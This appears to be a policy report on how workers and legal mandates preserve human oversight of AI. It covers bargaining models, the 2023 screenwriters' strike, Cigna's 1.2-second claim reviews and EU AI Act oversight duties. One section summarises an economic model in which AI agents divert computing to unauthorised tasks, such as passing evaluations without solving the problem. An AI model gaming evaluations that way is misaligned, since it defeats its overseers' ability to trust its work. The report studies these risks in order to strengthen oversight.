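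Formal authority may not be enough to keep control. Britain's tax agency still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends it. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor model for a loss of control that nobody resists.

Both sides of this exchange expect most people to lose whatever power their work gave them. They disagree about whether anyone would still be in charge of the AI. If the notes are right, a few owners and officials could oversee it very effectively while everyone else had no say.

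In a reply on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether being needed was ever what protected people. A single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite against anyone except serious criminals. Cowen thinks this is because powerful people seldom collude enough to exploit others. He expects the same of AI, since Chinese and American systems are unlikely to cooperate much with each other.

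Competition among the powerful helps workers most while employers are competing to hire them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on collusion, because each company can replace its own workers to save money, and each government can respond to its own budget.

Jedlička objects that accounts like this one leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so in them society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, and thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before it arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such resistance is or whether it would succeed. It does suggest that timing matters, because workers who expect to become unnecessary could use their leverage while they still have it to win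 rules that outlast it.

*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, which defends the paper, criticizes researchers who accept that AI could make people economically less relevant but avoid discussing the consequences for culture and the state. They instead debate whether machines will outcompete people at practically every task, including massage. A masseur whose job lasted forever would be evidence against full automation, but would have no more influence over a government run by AI than anyone else.

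### An essential task and an interchangeable worker

Even where production depends on a task, it may not depend on the particular person who does it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, provides a way to measure this difference. It divides a gain among several parties. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

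Suppose an owner and one worker together produce a gain of 1, and neither can produce anything alone. Two workers, A and B, could do the task, but the owner needs only one. The three people can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival creates the gain |
|---|---|
| Owner, A, B | A |
| Owner, B, A | B |
| A, owner, B | Owner |
| B, owner, A | Owner |
| A, B, owner | Owner |
| B, A, owner | Owner |

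The owner gets four-sixths of the gain and each worker gets one-sixth. With n interchangeable workers, the owner creates the gain unless the owner arrives first, which happens once in every n + 1 orders. The owner's share is therefore

n/(n+1).

A particular worker creates the gain only by arriving second, straight after the owner. Each worker's share is

1/(n(n+1)).

| Workers who could do the task | Owner's share | Each worker's share | All workers together |
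|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 100, in a union that acts as one | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |

The task is equally essential in every row, since there is no gain unless someone does it. But a lone worker gets half the gain, while a hundred separate workers get 1% between them. If the hundred form a union and only the union can agree to supply the work, the union gets half, as the lone worker does, and each member gets about 50 times as much as before.

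The contrast can be just as large inside one firm. Suppose production needs the owner, one irreplaceable specialist, and any one of 100 assistants. The owner and the specialist each get almost half, and the assistants get about 0.02% between them. Someone counting essential tasks would rate the specialist's task and the assistants' task equally, because production needs both.

Conversely, if two owners compete for one irreplaceable worker, the formula gives the worker two-thirds. This supports part of Cowen's reply, because divisions among the powerful do strengthen the people they need, but the formula gives nothing to a worker whom neither owner needs.

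The Shapley value is a rule for sharing and doesn't predict what people will be paid. Competition can leave workers with less than the rule would give them. With only two workers, the owner can ask each to undercut the other until one accepts barely more than they could earn elsewhere, which leaves them with much less than a sixth. Custom, law or a sense of fairness may instead give workers more than the rule would.

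### What else leverage depends on

The gain from employing a worker depends on how much the owner could produce without them. In the earlier example with four tasks, the worker added 0.23 to output when the machines' quality was 0.6 but only 0.02 when it was 0.99. A lone worker who got half of that gain would receive about 0.12 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

How long each side can wait matters too. Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. When offers follow one another quickly, the owner's share of the gain is

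w/(w + o),

where w is the fraction of its value that the gain loses for the workers with each month of delay, and o is the same fraction for the owner. If delay costs the workers 3% a month, because they have rent to pay, and costs the owner 1%, the owner gets three-quarters. A strike fund that reduced the workers' figure to 1% would bring them up to half. An owner can move the split the other way by building up stock before a dispute, or by using AI to keep some of the work going.

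The leverage workers gain from a strike also depends on how long it takes to train replacements. People with skills that take years to learn, such as senior reviewers, have more leverage, while those whose work a newcomer can learn in a morning have almost none. But this leverage gives the owner another reason to automate the task.

Workers find it hardest to coordinate when they are most interchangeable. If an owner needs only one of 100 workers, production continues even when 99 refuse to work, but if the owner needs 60, a strike by 41 is enough to disrupt it. Automation could make coordination easier, since a small group of remaining specialists may be able to organise more readily than a large workforce. But such a group would have few votes in an election and might attract little public sympathy if its members were highly paid.

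Finally, workers have more leverage if they can lawfully refuse to work. American air traffic controllers did essential work, but when almost 13,000 of them went on strike in August 1981, federal employees had no right to strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 who didn't return. Supervisors, military controllers and those who stayed at work kept a reduced service running. When the law gives a person authority to refuse, the refusal doesn't depend on outlasting the employer.

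### What screenwriters won in 2023

The 2023 Writers Guild of America strike shows what workers with leverage can win when AI is one of the issues. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days. Scripts are a bottleneck because most productions can't begin without one. The studios could not easily train replacements, and nobody expected AI systems at the time to write a usable series unaided. But the studios could wait, since they had finished programmes and large libraries to show.

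The guild estimated that the new contract was worth $233 million a year to writers, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. The guild also won minimum numbers of writers for many television series. The studios agreed that AI output would not count as source material, so they couldn't use it to reduce a writer's credit. They couldn't require writers to use AI, and they had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI.

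It's hard to say how much of this the writers could have won alone. The actors' union went on strike in July, which also stopped filming on finished scripts.

The contract gave writers influence over how studios use AI, so workers can use leverage to win more than money. But its terms mostly protect writers' pay, credit and working conditions. Writers didn't gain the right to inspect an AI system, correct it or decide what it may produce for an audience. The two sides also left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild only reserved its right to object.

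### Pay and control over AI

Workers who use their leverage to make AI safer have to give up some of what they could otherwise win for themselves. Suppose an agreement is worth $100 million to a union and an owner, and they split it equally. If the union also insists on independent checks of the company's AI that cost $20 million, only $80 million is left to split, and the workers get $40 million instead of $50 million. Because the workers pay half the cost of the checks while much of the benefit may go to customers or the public, a union could reasonably decide to ask for higher pay instead.

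What workers can ask for also depends on what they know. The three roles below are invented but typical. The technician keeps an AI data centre running, the labeller labels training examples, and the release approver decides whether to release a new version of the system.

| | What they can see | What they can stop | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Temperatures, faults and power use | The machines, including all their useful work | The equipment, but not how the AI behaves |
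| Data labeller | One example at a time | Their own labelling | A tiny part of the training data |
| Release approver | Test results and reports about the system | This release | The system, by requiring corrections before approval |

The technician could have the most bargaining power of the three. If few people can repair the cooling system, a technician who refuses to repair it could shut down the data centre within hours. But the technician can't tell from a temperature reading whether the AI is deceiving its users, and shutting everything down is too drastic a response to most faults. A technicians' union could demand that the company publish its safety tests, but somebody else would have to interpret them.

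A single labeller, like the annotator in the first section, has little of either. Many labellers together could stop training or demand to know what their labels are for. They could also change the system by mislabelling examples, but that would be sabotage rather than oversight because they would have no way to judge the result.

The release approver can have considerable control over the AI but hardly any bargaining power. Many people in the company may be able to read the test results, so the approver might not win a pay rise by threatening to leave. But while in the post, the approver can stop the release alone by refusing it, and can tell from the reports roughly what is wrong. This control comes from the authority the company gives the role. If managers can replace an approver who refuses with someone more agreeable, this control lasts only as long as they allow it.

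### When damage to one link stops everything

Weak links that might give workers power also give power to people who want to do harm. Jones warns that weak links may speed up AI's risks, because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the links, while an attacker needs to damage only one. In Jones's example, somebody could use an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

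The pharmacy formula from the first section shows the imbalance. Output starts at 1, and the table gives its new level when counting becomes ten times faster or ten times slower while checking stays the same.

| | Counting ten times faster | Counting ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are easy to substitute (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| Tasks are weak links (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The slowdown cuts output by 57% when the tasks are easy to substitute, but by 82% when they are weak links. A society in which people keep many essential tasks is therefore not necessarily safer.

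The AI's own tasks can be essential too, which makes the AI harder to stop for the same reason that essential workers have leverage. Suppose the pharmacy sells 400 prescriptions a day at $5 each, and software checks all the doses. If someone suspects the software is making mistakes and nobody else can check doses, switching it off costs the pharmacy $2,000 a day in lost sales. If one pharmacist can still check 80 by hand, the loss falls to $1,600, and with five pharmacists there is no loss. Having people who can take over the AI's work makes it cheaper to switch off, but only as long as the owner keeps paying them.

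### Human work and losses from misaligned AI

If people's work restrained AI, we might expect misaligned systems to cause smaller losses in an economy that keeps more human tasks. The model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) can be used to examine this. In it, firms combine labour with AI agents. Each agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. Owners know this happens but can't directly control how the agents use their capacity. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income.

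In the basic model, workers don't watch the AI agents or object to anything, and human labour restrains the agents only through wages. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents also value their firm's profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

Pinter then lets AI take over more of the tasks, while holding the amount of AI capacity fixed.

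| Share of tasks that need labour | Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 11.4% | 5.5% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 8.6% | 4.2% | 103 | 95 |
| 55% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 105 | 89 |

With fewer human tasks, agents divert less and disaster becomes less likely. Falling wages restrain the agents less than before, but useful AI work becomes more rewarding because AI can do more of the production. At these values, the second effect is stronger. If only the importance of labour changes and the productivity of AI's work stays the same, diversion and risk don't change.

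Workers' expected pay still falls by about 10% between the first row and the last, even after counting their benefit from the lower risk of disaster. A disaster in this example destroys 20% of everyone's income, including the owners', so being essential to production gives workers no special protection when one happens.

These results don't show that automation makes AI safer. Pinter chose the numbers for illustration, and if automation also leads firms to install more AI, the extra capacity can raise diversion again. The model also has no workers who notice a fault and refuse to continue, so it can't show whether such workers would help. It does show that keeping human tasks isn't enough by itself to reduce the losses.

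In a variation on the model, owners hire before the agents decide how to use their capacity. Each owner then has an extra reason to hire more workers, because a larger workforce makes useful AI work more valuable and so discourages the agents from diverting capacity. But the number of workers in the economy is fixed, so when every firm tries to hire more, they only bid up wages. Workers earn more, but at a given level of AI capacity the agents divert just as much as before.

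Paying for verification directly works better, within limits. In another variation, owners can buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for faulty work. Pinter finds that if firms together moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification, diversion and the risk of disaster would fall, and people would be better off. If firms bought more verification without cutting capacity, people might not gain overall, because useful production would expand, wages would rise and some of the agents' incentive to divert would return.

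## Human steps required by law

A company that lets an employee stop an AI system can withdraw that authority at any time. A law can remove that choice by requiring a person to make or supervise a decision, even after AI has learned to do the task well.

### What would keep evaluation human

Gan's model of execution and evaluation relies on some evaluation work never leaving human hands. In the model, the human labour behind each unit of an occupation's output is

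H = e × s + (1 − e) × r.

Here e is the share of tasks that are execution, s is the human labour each execution task still takes, and r is Gan's "oversight residual", the fraction of evaluation labour that stays human at any level of AI. In Gan's illustration, e is 0.6, s is 1 and r is 0.5, so H is 0.8. If AI took over all the execution, H would fall to 0.2, so a quarter of the original human labour would be permanent.

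Gan assumes that r is above zero but doesn't estimate its size. The model gives r the same value in every occupation, though Gan acknowledges that licensing and liability could make it vary. For r to be above zero, something has to stop firms from handing the last of their evaluation work to AI.

Licensing laws require human steps most directly. Under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for health care on grounds of medical necessity. This applies however accurate an insurer's software is. The rule restricts only denials and modifications, so it lets insurers approve requests automatically.

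Liability protects human oversight less than a legal requirement does. Suppose a mistake costs a firm $10,000 in damages and a human check costs $5. The check pays for itself if it prevents more than one mistake in every 2,000 decisions. Once AI makes only one mistake in 10,000, even a perfect check prevents an average of $1 in damages per decision, so the firm saves money by dropping the check and paying the damages. A firm might still want a person in the process to take the blame, but that person wouldn't need to evaluate anything.

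Even a strict licensing law may preserve very little labour. If a proper review takes ten minutes and regulators accept a signature that takes 1.2 seconds, a firm can comply by doing 0.2% of the work. Gan's r would still be above zero, but hardly anyone would be evaluating. Firms that pay for the human step also have a reason to lobby for the rule's repeal.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. Under the European Commission's July 2026 text of *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

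- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decline to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must provide the human overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

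Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each output. In Baum and Laux's terms, it requires a switch rather than a gate. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, a deployer could assign a few overseers to a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. The article therefore does little to preserve jobs, but the abilities it lists are close to oversight in the full sense. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or a share of faults that overseers must catch.

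These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that delayed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The Commission's text shows no change to the wording of Article 14. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026), and those standards could make the duties more exact.

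### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step.

Cigna's computer system PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compared claims with the company's list of accepted tests and procedures for particular illnesses, and flagged any whose treatment didn't match the diagnosis. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The system was more than a decade old and far simpler than current AI.

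Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 145 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. By a simple count, doctors had checked 100% of the denials.

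One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying there was no record of an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

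Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and a spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* called it a "mischaracterization". The company told ProPublica that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. But Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped develop PxDx, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

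Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The judge accepted that point in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

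However, the judge let the challenge to the review process continue. Cigna promised in its insurance plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. It argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of section 1367.01(e), since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

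At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, shows they were still gathering evidence, with a trial scheduled for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### How a mandate can make things worse

Ben Green's 2022 survey found that people mostly can't do what oversight rules ask of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he also argues that the rules can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise makes the system look safe enough to adopt, and if the system then causes harm, the agency and the software company can blame the person who approved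 the output.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to a failure may take the blame for it, even with little power to prevent it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators who misread the situation.

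Elish's idea also explains why liability may preserve a human role without preserving oversight. If a firm can shift blame to an employee, it has a reason to keep that employee even if they never catch a mistake. Cigna's case only partly fits, because individual doctors signed the letters and reporters named some of them, but the patients sued the company. Laws that hold the company responsible no matter who signed give it less reason to employ someone to take the blame.

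### The case for mandates

Cigna's history also contains an argument for requiring a human decision. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to reject it properly.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had required a real review costing $200, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings. A properly enforced rule would therefore have removed Cigna's financial reason to issue these denials, protecting patients without a doctor reviewing any of them. Cigna could argue that some of the tests were unnecessary and raised everyone's premiums, but it should address that by changing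 which claims the plan covers, not by promising a doctor's decision and failing to provide it.

A mandate also gives people outside the company a rule to enforce. The patients could challenge the review process because California law and their insurance plans required a medical professional to decide. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if doctors were "rubber-stamping" the software's output, it would be difficult to comply with that state's law. Without such rules, the company could treat a 1.2-second review as a matter of internal efficiency.

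Green's evidence is strongest against rules that require only a person's presence. The outside doctor's review of van Terheyden's case was also a human step, and it worked because the doctor read the record and didn't work for Cigna. One case can't show how often such reviews succeed, but it suggests that the conditions of the review matter more than whether a person takes part.

### A test for a genuine role

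Overseers need evidence about what a system has done to understand it, time to judge it, authority to stop it, and protection from losing their jobs for using that authority. A company can provide all of this on paper, so somebody also has to measure whether the overseers step in when they should. The table applies these five conditions to PxDx and the AI Act.

| Condition | PxDx, as ProPublica described it | Articles 14 and 26 |
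|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.2 seconds on average | No minimum |
| Access to evidence | Doctors didn't open patient files | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output |
| Authority to stop | Doctors formally made each denial | Overseers must be able to override or halt the system |
| Protection for refusing | None described, and scorecards tracked speed | "Support", but no explicit protection |
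| Measured rate of justified overrides | None described | Not required |

Time is the easiest condition to check from outside, since a regulator can divide the reviewers' working hours by the number of decisions. A company can show what evidence its reviewers had by keeping records of individual decisions. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital should be able to show what the clinician saw, the AI's confidence level, which version of the model was running, and whether the clinician could have intervened.

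Protecting people who refuse may be the condition that companies neglect most easily. McClune argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that the AI Act requires someone who can override a system, while the systems penalise that person. McClune also describes companies that dismissed senior staff and then brought them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may have excellent judgement, but they might not be rehired if they hold up production. A company could reduce that risk by counting time spent on justified objections as productive work, and by letting someone outside the production team decide whether to renew the contract.

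A low override rate doesn't by itself show whether a reviewer is good or bad. The override rate is still the most tempting measure because companies can count overrides automatically. The three invented reviewers below each override 1% of 10,000 outputs.

| | Faulty outputs | Faults overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Faults approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good AI | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
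| Rubber stamp, poor AI | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Random objections, poor AI | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

The useful measure is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer overrode, which was 90% for the careful reviewer, 10% for the rubber stamp and 1% for the one who objected at random. The share of overrides that were justified is also inadequate on its own. It was 100% for the rubber stamp and 90% for the careful reviewer, because the rubber stamp objected only to the most obvious faults.

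To estimate it, somebody has to examine the approvals as well as the overrides. An independent expert who rechecked 500 approved outputs from each reviewer would expect to find at most one fault among the careful reviewer's, about 45 among the rubber stamp's and 50 among the random reviewer's. Planted errors would give similar information if they resembled real ones.

Complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of sample. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would miss most mistaken denials. A congressional letter to Cigna said that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, but ProPublica reports that this figure concerned prior authorisations, which are requests for approval before treatment.

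### The cost of requiring a human when others don't

A legally required human step puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals can skip it. In the earlier example of falling costs, AI could eventually do a piece of work for about $3, while a human check still cost nearly $8. A firm that had to check everything would spend about $11 per piece, compared with about $3 for a foreign competitor without the rule, which would also deliver sooner.

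Governments can remove much of this disadvantage by applying a rule to everyone who sells in their market, wherever they are based. The AI Act does this for foreign providers that place high-risk systems on the EU market. But a European company still bears the cost when it uses such a system at home to make something for export. Market rules also help little where countries compete on speed, as they do in weapons and AI research.

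An agreement between countries could help in those cases, especially if each country's checks protect the others too. Suppose two countries can each require human checks that cost $10 billion a year. Each country's checks prevent $16 billion of harm, half of it to the other country. The table shows one country's net gain.

| | The other country requires checks | The other country doesn't |
|---|---|---|
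| This country requires checks | $6 billion | −$2 billion |
| This country doesn't | $8 billion | $0 |

Each country saves $2 billion by dropping its own checks, whatever the other does. But each is $6 billion better off if both keep their checks than if neither does. An agreement can secure that gain only if each country can tell whether the other is really doing the checks. Counting signatures would not be enough, because reviews that lasted 1.2 seconds would have passed.

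The United Kingdom has proposed a first step. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

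- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The guardrail about stepping in is close to this report's definition of oversight, and independent checks could reveal whether a human role is genuine. But Burnham was concerned more with AI systems that improve themselves without human direction than with people who approve insurance claims or code. The proposal doesn't require a person at any particular step or say how much time, evidence or authority an overseer should have. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion, which could specify some of these requirements.

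Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. Waiting avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but the human step may have no legal force in Britain while the talks continue. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to take part. Companies in those two countries build most of the leading AI models, so an agreement without them would leave its members competing against the firms whose systems they most want people to control.
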